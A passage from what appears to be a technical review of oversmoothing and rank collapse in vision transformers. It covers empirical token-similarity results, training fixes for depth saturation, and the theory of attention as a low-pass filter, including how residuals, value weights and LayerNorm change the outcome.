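The same paper introduces an Information Scrambling Index, which is meant to measure how far patch information has spread between tokens. At each block, one linear decoder reconstructs a patch's initial embedding from that patch's token alone. A second decoder can also use tokens at other positions, with the same table of mixing weights for every image. The index is the second decoder's score minus the first's, where a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

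The index falls slightly below zero in the last blocks of ViT-S and stays between 0.004 and 0.009 through most of ViT-B. In the second half of ViT-L it rises from 0.007 to 0.031. Krishna Kumar calls this rise "chaotic diffusion", though the advantage is only about 3% of the scale.

Krishna Kumar also reads negative values as a sign of harmful mixing. But the decoder with access to all tokens can always match the single-token decoder by giving the other positions zero weight, so it does worse only if it is fitted imperfectly. The table of weights is also fixed, while attention may move content to different places in different images, so a low index is weak evidence that little mixing has taken place.

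Dovonon and colleagues tracked the deviation-to-mean ratio, raw cosine and effective rank through the layers of ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and DeiT3-L on ImageNet. Patch tokens became more similar overall in all four models, but effective rank didn't fall steadily. It stayed fairly high in the 12-block models and dropped further in the deeper ones. In a ViT-Ti, a much smaller model for CIFAR's small images, the tokens became less similar on all three measures. The architecture alone therefore doesn't make patch tokens converge. They attribute the difference mainly to the learned value and projection weights.

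Tokens can also become similar in models trained on small images. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-100. In every layer they plotted, the most common cosine similarity between tokens was 1.0. They call this partial rank collapse, meaning that many but not all tokens point in the same direction.

An average can hide a large group of tokens that all point the same way. If 70% of an image's tokens pointed in the same direction and the rest in unrelated directions, the mean cosine would be about 0.49, almost the same as ViT-L's final value in the table. A histogram of the pairwise cosines would reveal the group, and marking its members on the image would show whether they simply cover a plain background.

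### The effect of the training objective

Xue, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared two 48-block transformers of the same width in *A Study on Transformer Configuration and Training Objective*. They trained one to classify images from the average of its patch tokens. They pre-trained the other as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which receives part of an image and reconstructs the hidden patches, and then fine-tuned it for classification.

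The cosine similarity between centred patch tokens rose with depth in the supervised model and in CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. In the MAE, it stayed flat until about block 40 and then rose slightly.

Xue and colleagues' explanation is that classification needs only a summary of the whole image, which identical tokens could supply. An MAE has to predict different content at different positions, so identical tokens would do badly. However, a loss on individual patches doesn't always keep tokens diverse. When Weng and colleagues added the iBOT patch loss, effective rank fell. The prediction target for each patch probably matters too.

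It isn't entirely clear what these curves measure, because Xue and colleagues follow the method of *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* but don't make clear whether they took absolute values. If they did, the rise suggests that the deviations line up along fewer directions; otherwise, it reflects deviations of increasingly unequal length, as in Krishna Kumar's ViT-L. Either way, the curves can't show whether the mean component grew.

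Xue and colleagues also found that the standard deviation of the tokens around their average rose with depth in both models, and faster in the MAE. The absolute differences between tokens therefore grew even in the supervised model.

A model's similarity values are best compared with published values from a model with the same objective and a similar depth, computed with the same measure. For DINO models, the stage of training should also be similar.

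### Does similarity stop accuracy from improving with depth?

Wang and colleagues blame the early saturation of vision transformers on "attention collapse or patch uniformity". Attention collapse is measured between layers, while patch uniformity is measured between patches. The evidence that either causes saturation is weak.

The drop in accuracy that started the discussion is very small. Zhou and colleagues report 79.4% with 24 blocks and 79.3% with 32, and another table in their paper lists the same two models at 79.3% and 79.2%. The main question is why accuracy didn't improve with the extra blocks. *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* reports a similar result for DeiT-Base, which scored 82.1% with both 12 and 24 blocks, but offers patch similarity only as a possible partial explanation.

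The best evidence that similar attention maps reduce accuracy comes from experiments that change the maps. Zhou and colleagues replaced standard attention with Re-attention, which mixes the attention maps of different heads. In the 32-block model, the number of blocks with similar maps fell from 16 to 0 and accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.9%. The gain grew from 0.2 points at 16 blocks to 1.6 at 32, as one would expect if Re-attention were correcting a problem that worsens with depth.

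But randomly dropping attention weights, another way to reduce the similarity, halved the number of similar blocks, to 8, and raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Zhou and colleagues point out that the block outputs remained similar in that experiment, which could explain the small gain. Re-attention also changes what a layer can compute, so its benefit may not come from lower similarity.

In another experiment, they reused a single set of attention maps across the last 15 blocks of the 32-block model, with no loss of accuracy. The deep blocks evidently gained nothing from having their own maps. This could be because similarity had made the maps useless, or because those blocks had never learned to do anything different during training.

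Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, treated depth as a training problem. Their baseline used stochastic depth, a regularizer that randomly skips blocks during training. Models with 24 and 36 blocks failed before training ended at the default rate, but raising the rate was enough to make them train.

They then added LayerScale, which multiplies each channel of every attention and MLP update by a learned factor. The factors start close to zero in deep models, so each block initially changes the tokens very little. All the models in the next table have tokens with 384 entries.

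| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 12 blocks | 16 or 18 blocks | 24 blocks | 32 or 36 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, standard attention | 77.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| Touvron and colleagues, default skipping rate | 79.9 | 80.1 | 78.9 (failed) | 78.9 (failed) |
| Same, rate adjusted to depth | 79.9 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Same, with LayerScale | 80.5 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 82.9 |

LayerScale doesn't expand the set of functions the network can represent, because its factors can be absorbed into the weight matrices before them. A 36-block model without LayerScale could have computed the same function as the better model with it, but training didn't produce the necessary weights. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that depth itself limits the network through smoothing.

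A control experiment gives more support to the training explanation. Touvron and colleagues took the final LayerScale factors from one run, fixed them, and trained the network again. The 36-block network reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the factors could change during training. The benefit apparently depended on how the factors changed during training as well as on the small updates they produced.

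This makes the result of Zhou and colleagues look less surprising, because they tuned the training settings on a base model and reused them at every depth, although deeper models may need different ones. DeiT-Small also shows how much the recipe matters. Going from 12 to 24 blocks lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points in *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*, but raised it by 1.1 points when Touvron and colleagues adjusted the skipping rate.

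Even with an adjusted rate, accuracy fell back to 80.7% at 48 blocks. The CaiT models, which combine LayerScale with a separate final stage for the class token, kept improving with depth. Versions with 24, 36 and 48 main blocks reached 82.7%, 83.3% and 83.5%.

Similarity could still play a role. Touvron and colleagues base their case on accuracy and update size, and LayerScale may also have kept patch tokens more distinct. A fairly direct test would measure patch similarity in 36-block models with and without LayerScale, then vary the similarity while keeping training equally stable.

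The MAE results show the same difficulty. Xue and colleagues made their networks deeper and narrower, keeping computation about the same. The accuracy of the supervised Base models held up to about 50 blocks and then fell, and that of the Large models declined sooner. MAE models improved up to 48 blocks. The Base model's accuracy rose from 83.3% with 12 blocks to 84.2% with 48, and the Huge model's rose from 86.9% with 32 blocks to 87.1% with 64.

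The models with lower similarity also benefited more from depth. But the two groups differed in their whole training procedure, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that training stability may be a confounder. The MAE models also became unstable at 96 blocks. CaiT shows that supervised models can benefit from depth if their width stays the same and training is stable.

When Krishna Kumar claims that deeper vision transformers often perform worse, performance refers mainly to how evenly the average representations of the classes spread out. ViT-B does better than ViT-L on this measure, but ViT-L comes first on the measure that Krishna Kumar treats as accuracy in the final comparison, with 0.876 against 0.808 for ViT-B. Krishna Kumar analyses finished models without changing their training, and describes the paper's claims as correlational.

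Depth severely reduces accuracy in networks without residual connections. Masumura and Taki trained such networks on CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell from 40% with two blocks to 1%, the level of random guessing, with 12. Their modified attention, which carries attention scores from one layer to the next, raised accuracy at four blocks from 32% to 64%, but accuracy at 12 blocks was still 1%. The drop could come from tokens becoming nearly identical, from gradients that no longer train the early blocks, or from both.

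Rising similarity and saturation occurred together in several ordinary vision transformers from 2021, but better training removed much of the saturation. If a deep model has stopped improving, it makes sense to adjust stochastic depth and try LayerScale before adding a remedy for oversmoothing.

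## What attention does on its own: rank collapse and low-pass filtering

Most proofs about oversmoothing concern a network nobody uses in practice, a stack of self-attention layers without residual connections, MLPs or LayerNorm. Each layer averages the tokens and applies a linear map to the result. The tokens usually converge, but the number of layers this takes depends on the weights and is hard to predict from the best-known theorems.

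### Averaging two tokens

Suppose each layer replaces two tokens $x_1$ and $x_2$ by weighted averages, using the attention matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new tokens are $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$ and $0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$. Their sum is unchanged, so the mean component is too, but their difference shrinks to $0.4(x_1 - x_2)$. After 12 such layers, the difference is about 0.000017 of its original size.

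This calculation doesn't depend on the content of the tokens. They converge even if each gives itself less weight than it gives the other. If each token gives itself a weight of 0.1 and the other 0.9, the difference between them changes sign at every layer but still shrinks to 0.8 times its previous size.

*Mind the Gap*, a study of attention layers at initialization, argues that collapse with depth arises naturally from repeated matrix multiplication, which many architectures share. Attention, however, recomputes its weights from the tokens at every layer. As the tokens become more alike, so do their attention weights, which can greatly speed up the collapse.

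### Splitting an attention network into paths

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, analysed this effect. They start by writing the network as a sum. In layer $\ell$, head $h$ multiplies the token matrix by an attention matrix $A_h^\ell$ on the left and by a weight matrix $W_h^\ell$ on the right, which combines the head's value and output matrices. The layer adds up the results of its heads. Substituting each layer into the next gives, for $L$ layers,

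$$X_L = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \left(A_{h_L}^L \cdots A_{h_1}^1\right) X_0 \left(W_{h_1}^1 \cdots W_{h_L}^L\right) + \mathbf{1}b^\top.$$

The last term collects the biases and adds the same vector to every token. Each term in the sum is a path through one head per layer. Two layers with two heads each have four paths, and 12 layers with 12 heads each have about 9 trillion.

The matrices on the left mix tokens, while those on the right change each token's channels separately. A product of matrices whose rows sum to one also has rows that sum to one, so every path is one weighted average followed by a linear map. The paths aren't independent, because the attention matrices in layer 5 depend on tokens that all the earlier paths produced together.

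Extra heads don't prevent collapse. They increase the number of paths exponentially with depth, but if every path makes the tokens identical, the sum of the paths does too.

### Where the double exponent comes from

To measure how close the tokens are to being identical, Dong and colleagues subtract one vector from all of them and keep what is left:

$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top,$$

where $x$ is the vector that makes the remainder as small as possible. They call this the residual, although it has nothing to do with residual connections. If size means the Frobenius norm, the best $x$ is the average token and $\mathrm{res}(X)$ is the deviation component. Their own measure of size, written $\|\cdot\|_{1,\infty}$, is the square root of the largest absolute column sum times the largest absolute row sum. A residual of zero means that all tokens are equal, which is stronger than rank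 one.

Now write $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$, with $R = \mathrm{res}(X)$, and leave out the biases. The attention scores $X W_{QK} X^\top/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices and $d_{qk}$ is the number of entries in a query, then split into four terms. Two of them are constant along each row, so the softmax cancels them. What remains is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathbf{1}r^\top + E\right), \qquad E = \frac{R\,W_{QK}R^\top}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}.$$

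The term $\mathbf{1}r^\top$ is the same in every row. If $E$ were zero, all tokens would use the same attention weights and receive the same average, so the collapse would be complete after one layer. Any differences that survive the layer must come from $E$, which contains $R$ twice. The resulting differences in weights then multiply $R$ once more. For small $R$, the new residual is therefore of the order of the old one cubed:

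$$\|\mathrm{res}(X')\|_{1,\infty} \le c\,\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|_{1,\infty}^3, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is an upper limit, over all layers, on the product of the norms of the query–key matrix and the value matrix. With $H$ heads per layer, $c$ becomes $4\beta H/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$. Applying the inequality $L$ times gives

$$\sqrt{c}\,\|\mathrm{res}(X_L)\|_{1,\infty} \le \left(\sqrt{c}\,\|\mathrm{res}(X_0)\|_{1,\infty}\right)^{3^L}.$$

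The bound is called "doubly exponential" because the depth appears in an exponent of an exponent. If the quantity in brackets starts at 0.9, the bound is 0.73, 0.39, 0.058 and 0.0002 after layers one to four. If it starts at 1.1, the bound grows without limit and gives no useful information.

The two-token example can also show the effect of recomputing the attention weights at each layer. Let the tokens be $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, let each attention score be 0.424 times the product of the two tokens' second entries, and let the value map leave tokens unchanged. The first layer then has the same weights as before, 0.7 and 0.3, but later layers have different weights.

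| Layer | Recomputed weights | Difference left, recomputed weights | Difference left, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.5002 / 0.4998 | 0.0000084 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.5 / 0.5 (nearly exact) | about $10^{-16}$ | 0.026 |

### How far the theorem reaches

The bound shrinks only if $\sqrt{c}$ times the initial residual is below 1, so the weights must be small and the tokens already fairly alike, which are demanding conditions. For example, with 196 tokens, 768 channels, 12 heads and queries of 64 entries, as in ViT-B/16, the residual is at least 39 if the entries of $R$ average 0.1 in absolute size. The bound would then shrink only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0001, and $\beta$ exceeds that even when the entries of the weight matrices average 0.00002 in absolute size.

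Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic because they saw convergence well outside it. In the table's example, $4\beta/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$ is about 1.7, so the bound does not guarantee convergence, yet the tokens collapse within four layers.

The proof also has gaps, which Wang and colleagues found in the preprint. To show that a small $E$ makes the rows of $A$ nearly equal, the proof replaces $e^t$ with the upper bound $1 + 2t$. This bound fails once $t$ exceeds about 1.26, so the proof is valid only if the entries in each row of $E$ differ by at most about 1. Dong and colleagues confirmed to them that this assumption was missing.

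A later step uses an inequality between norms that isn't true in general. In a two-token counterexample, the left side is 4 and the right side, which should be larger, is 3. Wang and colleagues also objected to inequalities that hold only for non-negative entries, which absolute values can partly fix. When they wrote, they were still talking with Dong and colleagues about the remaining problems.

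The false inequality seems to affect the constant $c$ more than the conclusion. It uses the largest of $n$ numbers where it should use their sum. Using the sum multiplies $c$ by $\sqrt{n}$, which is 14 for 196 tokens, but doesn't change the cube.

The missing assumption matters more, because it restricts the theorem to tokens whose differences already have little effect on attention. The theorem therefore describes how the collapse finishes but doesn't prove that it begins. If the multiplier in the two-token example is raised from 0.424 to 5, each token gives nearly all its attention weight to itself. The tokens keep 99.9% of their difference after 12 layers and 99.6% after 40, then collapse suddenly after more than 600 layers.

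Experiments partly address what the proof leaves open. Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from three language models (BERT, Albert and XLNet) and ran them on 32 text excerpts of 128 tokens each. The residual fell rapidly relative to the size of the whole token matrix, in both trained and untrained versions. So collapse without residual connections is common at realistic weights, at least in language models not retrained to work without them.

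In a smaller experiment, the speed of collapse depended on the weights. The researchers trained a single transformer layer to move two points along two circular arcs, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. Without a residual connection or an MLP, the two points drifted toward each other when the layer had 32 hidden dimensions. With 128 dimensions, which gave the layer larger weight norms at initialization, the drift was hardly visible.

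They also tested whether networks with residual connections depend on short paths. A residual connection lets a path skip a layer, so path lengths range from zero to the full depth. In three small transformers trained to memorize labels, sort letters and find convex hulls, they ran random subsets of paths of one length at a time. Paths through a single attention head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Loss of rank could explain this, but training had adjusted the paths to work as a sum, so a long path may be useless alone for other reasons.

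In *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, Cirrincione (2026) accepts the collapse result for the regime Dong and colleagues studied, but considers it an incomplete account of transformers.

### Attention as a low-pass filter

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a simpler route that needs no assumption about the size of the weights. They look at one channel at a time, as a column $z$ of $n$ numbers, one per patch. Let $\mathrm{DC}[z]$ be its mean component and $\mathrm{HC}[z]$ its deviation component. They define an operation $f$ as a low-pass filter if, for every $z$,

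$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{\|\mathrm{HC}[f^t(z)]\|_2}{\|\mathrm{DC}[f^t(z)]\|_2} = 0,$$

where $f^t$ means applying $f$ repeatedly, $t$ times. Their Theorem 1 states that every softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter in this sense.

The proof uses just two properties of the matrix: all its entries are positive, and each row sums to one. Because the rows sum to one, $A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$, so a column of equal values passes through unchanged. In other words, $\mathbf{1}$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a classical result on positive matrices, then implies that every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Repeated multiplication shrinks the parts of $z$ that belong to those eigenvalues until only a constant column is left:

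$$A^t z \to \mathbf{1}\,u^\top z.$$

The vector $u$ holds positive weights that sum to one, so every token converges to the same weighted average of the original tokens. Patches that receive more attention usually have larger weights. For example, if the second row of the two-token matrix were $(0.5, 0.5)$, the limit would be $0.625x_1 + 0.375x_2$.

The theorem as stated has a small exception when the limiting average $u^\top z$ is exactly zero, because the mean component may then vanish too. With the 0.7/0.3 matrix, the column $(1, -1)$ has a mean of zero at every layer, so the ratio in the definition is always undefined.

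Since the proof doesn't depend on how the network computes its attention scores, the theorem covers dot-product attention and several alternatives. It holds for both random and trained weights, so it can't explain why some trained models homogenize more than others.

A transformer's attention matrix changes from layer to layer, so Wang and colleagues add the corollary that the product of any sequence of softmax attention matrices is also a low-pass filter. They show that the product has positive entries and rows that sum to one, and then apply Theorem 1 to it. But Theorem 1 is about repeating a single matrix. The proof therefore shows that the tokens converge if the network repeats the same $L$ attention matrices indefinitely. It doesn't establish convergence for an endless sequence of different matrices.

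Tokens may not converge even if every attention weight is positive. In the two-token example, suppose layer $k$ puts a weight of $\frac{1}{2(k+1)^2}$ on the other token, which is 1/8 in the first layer and 1/18 in the second. The difference between the tokens then shrinks by factors of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. The product of all these factors is exactly 1/2, so at least half the difference remains at any depth.

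The tokens do converge if every attention weight in every layer is at least some fixed $m > 0$. With $n$ tokens, each output is then $nm$ times their plain average, which is the same for every token, plus $1 - nm$ times some other weighted average. In each channel, the gap between the highest and lowest token values therefore shrinks to at most $1 - nm$ times its previous size with each layer.

If all attention scores lie between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the smallest possible attention weight is $1/(1 + (n-1)e^{2\alpha})$. With 196 patches and $\alpha = 1$, each feature's range across patches must shrink by at least 14% per layer, so at most 17% of it remains after 12 layers. With $\alpha = 5$, the guaranteed shrinkage over 12 layers is only about 0.05%.

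### What "high frequency" means

In Wang and colleagues' theorems, "high frequency" means any deviation from the average, so shuffling the 196 patches of an image does not change the size of the mean or deviation component.

A channel that is +1 in the left half of the image and −1 in the right half has a mean of zero and a deviation component of length 14. So does a channel that alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard, and the definition therefore treats the two alike.

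Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measure frequency in the usual spatial sense. They arrange the tokens in their grid, apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform, and compare the log amplitude at the highest frequency, 1.0π, with the log amplitude at zero. A pattern at 1.0π alternates from one patch to the next. By this measure, the chessboard is entirely high-frequency, while the left–right channel has 82% of its squared amplitude at the lowest nonzero frequency.

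Park and Kim found that attention layers in a vision transformer on ImageNet almost always reduced the relative amplitude at frequency 1.0π, except in the early layers, where they increased it. MLPs also increased it. Park and Kim therefore call attention a low-pass filter, the same phrase Wang and colleagues use for their theorem. Park and Kim's result is an empirical observation about spatial patterns in a trained network, while the theorem concerns the limit of many repetitions, so the early layers don't contradict it.

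Park and Kim's measure compares the highest frequency with zero frequency, which is the mean component, so it can fall because the mean has grown, even if fine detail hasn't shrunk. They also measured variance within the feature maps and found that attention tended to reduce it, MLPs tended to increase it, and overall it tended to grow with depth. Differences between positions can therefore grow in absolute terms across a network even though its attention layers reduce them.

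Some papers use both senses. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* defines the high-frequency part as the tokens minus their mean, but illustrates rank collapse with a plot of amplitude at 1.0π. If the high-frequency part, defined this way, lost its chessboard-like patterns but kept its broad ones, the amplitude in that plot would fall steeply even though the patch tokens were still easy to tell apart.

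Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, use "high-frequency" in yet another sense, to mean fine detail in the pixels of the input image. They filtered the ImageNet validation images and compared a ViT-B with the convolutional ResNet-50. The ViT-B was more accurate on the original images (82.0% against 79.8%) and on images with only low frequencies, but less accurate on images with only high frequencies. They suggest the low-pass theorem as a possible explanation.

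Their other results cast doubt on that explanation. Training the same ViT-B on images with small adversarial high-frequency changes improved its accuracy on high-frequency images and raised its accuracy on ordinary images to 83.0%. Learning from a convolutional teacher also helped with high frequencies. Neither method replaced softmax attention, so the weakness must depend at least partly on training.

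### The bound on a single layer

Theorem 1 concerns the limit and gives no speed. For that, Wang and colleagues bound how much of the deviation component can survive one attention layer with a single head:

$$\|\mathrm{HC}[AXW_V]\|_F \le \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha} + n - 1}}\;\|W_V\|_2\;\|\mathrm{HC}[X]\|_F,$$

where $\alpha$ is again the largest absolute attention score and $\|W_V\|_2$ is the most that the value matrix can stretch any vector. If the product of the two factors is below 1 in every layer, the deviation component decays exponentially. The table gives the square-root factor for $n = 196$, along with the value norm needed to bring the product below 1.

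| Largest score α | Square-root factor | $\|W_V\|_2$ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.68 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 6.55 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 0.072 |

The square-root factor is never below 1, so the bound guarantees shrinkage only if the value matrix is small. In the first row, all scores are zero, so attention takes a plain average and the tokens become identical after one layer. The bound would still allow the deviation component to keep its full size.

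The bound is loose because the proof multiplies the size of the deviation component by the most that $A$ can stretch any column. That factor is at least 1, since $A$ leaves constant columns unchanged. But the deviation component has no constant part, so the factor by which $A$ scales it can be much smaller. For the matrix with 0.7 and 0.3, the bound is 1.18 and the true factor is 0.4.

A factor above 1 is still possible when attention is sharply focused. Suppose one of 196 tokens has the value 1 in some channel and the others have 0. If half the tokens attend almost entirely to that token and the rest attend to tokens with the value 0, half end up near 1 and half near 0. The length of the deviation component rises from about 1 to about 7 in a single layer, although the range of values has not grown.

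The bound also concerns absolute size, so a value matrix that shrinks everything equally can produce the guaranteed shrinkage without making the tokens more alike. A value matrix can also raise the deviation-to-mean ratio if it stretches the directions in which tokens differ more than it stretches the direction of their mean. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out because it doesn't include value matrices.

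Later accounts can make the bound look stronger than it is. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* restates it as a reduction by a "collapsing ratio" λ, without requiring λ to be below 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that multiple heads can only slow the convergence, because the bound grows with the number of heads. A larger upper bound allows slower convergence but doesn't show that it happens.

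Their test on a real model is better evidence than the bound. They removed the residual connections from a trained 12-layer DeiT-S and measured the size of the deviation component at each layer, with and without the MLPs. It fell roughly exponentially in both cases. The test has the same limitation as the language-model experiments, because the weights had been trained for the complete architecture. It also measures only the deviation component, so part of the fall may come from tokens shrinking as a whole.

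### From the limit to 12 or 40 layers

A limit theorem guarantees that the deviation-to-mean ratio eventually falls below any threshold and stays there, but it doesn't give the depth at which this happens. With a fixed attention matrix, the rate depends on the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. In the two-token example, this eigenvalue is the factor that multiplies the difference between the tokens.

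| Weight on itself / on the other token | Factor per layer | Left after 12 layers | Left after 24 layers | Left after 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.002% | $3 \times 10^{-8}$% | $10^{-14}$% |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.80 | 6.9% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.90 | 28% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.995 / 0.005 | 0.99 | 89% | 79% | 67% |

All four matrices satisfy Theorem 1 and have the same limit. After 12 layers, one nearly removes the difference between the tokens and another hardly changes it. So the fact that attention is a low-pass filter is not enough to predict how similar the tokens of a 12-layer or even a 40-layer model will be.

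A very small difference between tokens remains usable until rounding removes it. Suppose two tokens have values near 1 in some channel and differ by 0.000017. In 32-bit arithmetic the difference spans about 140 rounding steps, but in bfloat16 both values would usually round to the same number. If the channel's mean were zero, even bfloat16 could represent the difference, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near zero.

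One can measure the effect of averaging in a particular model by saving each head's attention matrix $A$ and normalized input $Y$, then comparing the deviation-to-mean ratio of the patch tokens in $AY$ with the ratio in $Y$. This isolates the averaging because the value matrix has not yet been applied. The class token should stay in the multiplication, since patches that attend to it to different degrees become less alike, but its row can be dropped before computing the ratios.

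## How residual connections, value weights and normalization change the outcome

A real vision transformer adds each attention update to the token instead of replacing the token. The value weights determine whether the update reinforces what the tokens share or cancels part of it.

### A residual connection in the two-token example

Take the attention matrix with weights 0.7 and 0.3 again. Give each token a single channel, multiply the output of attention by a value weight $h$, and add the result to the token:

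$$X' = X + hAX.$$

Averaging leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the difference between the tokens by 0.4. The whole layer therefore multiplies the mean by $1 + h$ and the difference by $1 + 0.4h$.

| Residual | Value weight | Mean multiplied by | Difference multiplied by | Change in deviation-to-mean ratio per layer | After 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | × 0.4 | × 0.00002 |
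| Yes | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | × 0.7 | × 0.014 |
| Yes | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.04 | × 0.95 | × 0.51 |
| Yes | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | × 1.6 | × 281 |
| Yes | −3 | −2 | −0.2 | × 0.1 | × $10^{-12}$ |

With a value weight of 1, the difference between the tokens grows about 57-fold over 12 layers, but their mean grows 4,096-fold, so the tokens become more alike.

A value weight of −0.5 subtracts half of the weighted average from each token. Since the average contains all of the mean but only 40% of the difference, this removes 50% of the mean and only 20% of the difference. The same low-pass attention matrix can therefore make tokens more distinct. Photo editors sharpen images in much the same way, by subtracting a blurred copy.

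For this matrix, only weights between about −1.43 and 0 sharpen the differences. A weight of −3 subtracts so much that the mean changes sign and doubles in size.

### Which pattern dominates in the limit

Dovonon and colleagues extend this calculation to many tokens and channels. Write $H$ for the transpose of $W_V W_O$, the product of the value and output matrices. If every layer uses the same $A$ and $H$, then

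$$\mathrm{vec}(X_\ell) = (I + H \otimes A)\,\mathrm{vec}(X_{\ell-1}),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ stacks the columns of a matrix into one long vector. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ combines the two matrices so that $A$ acts across tokens and $H$ across channels.

Each eigenvector $u$ of $A$ is a pattern over the patches, and each eigenvector $v$ of $H$ is a direction in channel space. A token matrix of the form $uv^\top$ keeps its form from layer to layer and only changes size, by the factor

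$$1 + \lambda^H \lambda^A,$$

where $\lambda^H$ and $\lambda^A$ are the two eigenvalues. The initial tokens are a sum of such pieces, and after enough layers the piece with the largest factor in absolute value outgrows the rest. The result depends on which piece that is:

- If it has $\lambda^A = 1$, its pattern over the patches is constant. All tokens approach the same vector, which gives input convergence, angle convergence and rank collapse.
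- If it has the smallest eigenvalue of $A$, its pattern has both positive and negative entries. The tokens approach one line through the origin but stay on both sides of it. This is rank collapse without input or angle convergence. (The paper misprints this case in the main text and gives it correctly in the appendix.)
- If several pieces tie for the largest factor, the tokens can keep a rank above one.

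Exact ties are unlikely in trained weights, so rank collapse is still the usual outcome under these assumptions. However, the residual connection makes it possible to avoid convergence to a single vector. A non-constant pattern dominates if all eigenvalues of $H$ lie between −1 and 0, while the constant pattern dominates if they are all positive.

When the value matrix has eigenvalues of both signs, one strong positive eigenvalue can determine the limit. Suppose one channel has a value weight of 1 and another has −0.5, and all means and differences start at 1. After 12 layers, the first channel has a mean of 4,096 and a difference of 57, while the second channel's mean and difference are both below 0.1. The second channel's difference has grown relative to its mean, but the first channel is so much larger that the tokens as a whole are nearly identical.

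The proof relies on a mistaken claim that a positive attention matrix has only real eigenvalues, which limits the list of cases. The Perron–Frobenius theorem doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three tokens are arranged in a circle, and each gives a weight of 0.8 to the next token and 0.1 each to itself and the remaining token. Two of the eigenvalues are then $-0.35 \pm 0.61i$. With a value weight of −0.5, the corresponding patterns grow by 21% per layer and move around the circle, so the tokens never settle. The conclusion that convergence to one vector is avoidable still holds.

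### Comparing the theory with trained models

The theory assumes a single head, the same attention and weights in every layer, and no MLP or LayerNorm. With several heads, the update is a sum of terms with different attention matrices, and its eigenvalues no longer split into simple products. The results also describe only the limit, not how quickly it is reached.

Dovonon and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of $H$ in trained vision models skew negative, while those in language models are spread evenly around zero. But patch tokens still became more alike in their ImageNet models, so the overall skew is a poor predictor of homogenization.

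A stronger test is to train models with restricted eigenvalues. In a small CIFAR-100 model, attention raised the deviation-to-mean ratio by 0.42 when the eigenvalues were kept between −1 and 0, and lowered it by 0.12 when they were kept between 0 and 1. Both results match the theory. In ViT-S on ImageNet, the attention layers changed the ratio only slightly and in the wrong direction, by −0.05 in the model meant to sharpen and +0.04 in the one meant to smooth. Over the whole network, the restriction had little effect on the ratio or on cosine similarity.

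The signs of LayerNorm's learned scale may explain part of this failure. Vision transformers apply LayerNorm before attention, and only to the copy of the tokens that attention receives (Pre-LN). A negative scale flips the sign of that copy but not of the residual connection. In the two-token example, a scale of −1 turns a value weight of −0.5 into an effective weight of +0.5, so each layer multiplies the ratio by 0.8 instead of 1.6.

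Dovonon and colleagues saw this reversal when they applied a single layer to an image 128 times. In Post-LN, where LayerNorm follows the residual addition, negative scales didn't reverse the behaviour, though sharpening layers tended to be unstable. Anyone who computes these eigenvalues for a vision transformer should therefore multiply LayerNorm's scale into the value matrix first.

### Whether residuals and MLPs only delay convergence

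Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They show that a residual connection adds 1 to their bound on how much of the deviation component survives a layer. The bound is then always above 1, so it no longer implies that the deviation component vanishes. But they argue that residual connections and MLPs amplify the mean and deviation components by the same factor, so high frequencies are "continuously diluted" with depth.

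This doesn't follow from the bound, which limits the size of the deviation component but not how fast the mean grows. The claim about equal factors also fails once the attention update is added to the residual. For example, with a value weight of −0.5, the layer halves the mean but keeps 80% of the difference between tokens.

An MLP can also treat the two components differently, even though it processes each token separately. For example, if an MLP computes $\max(0, x - 1)$ on two one-channel tokens, 1.1 and 0.9, its updates are 0.1 and 0. Adding these to the tokens gives 1.2 and 0.9, which raises the deviation-to-mean ratio from 0.10 to 0.14. Dovonon and colleagues measured this ratio in six ordinary vision models. MLPs raised it in every model except DeiT3-L, and attention lowered it in every model except ViT-L, where it made almost no difference.

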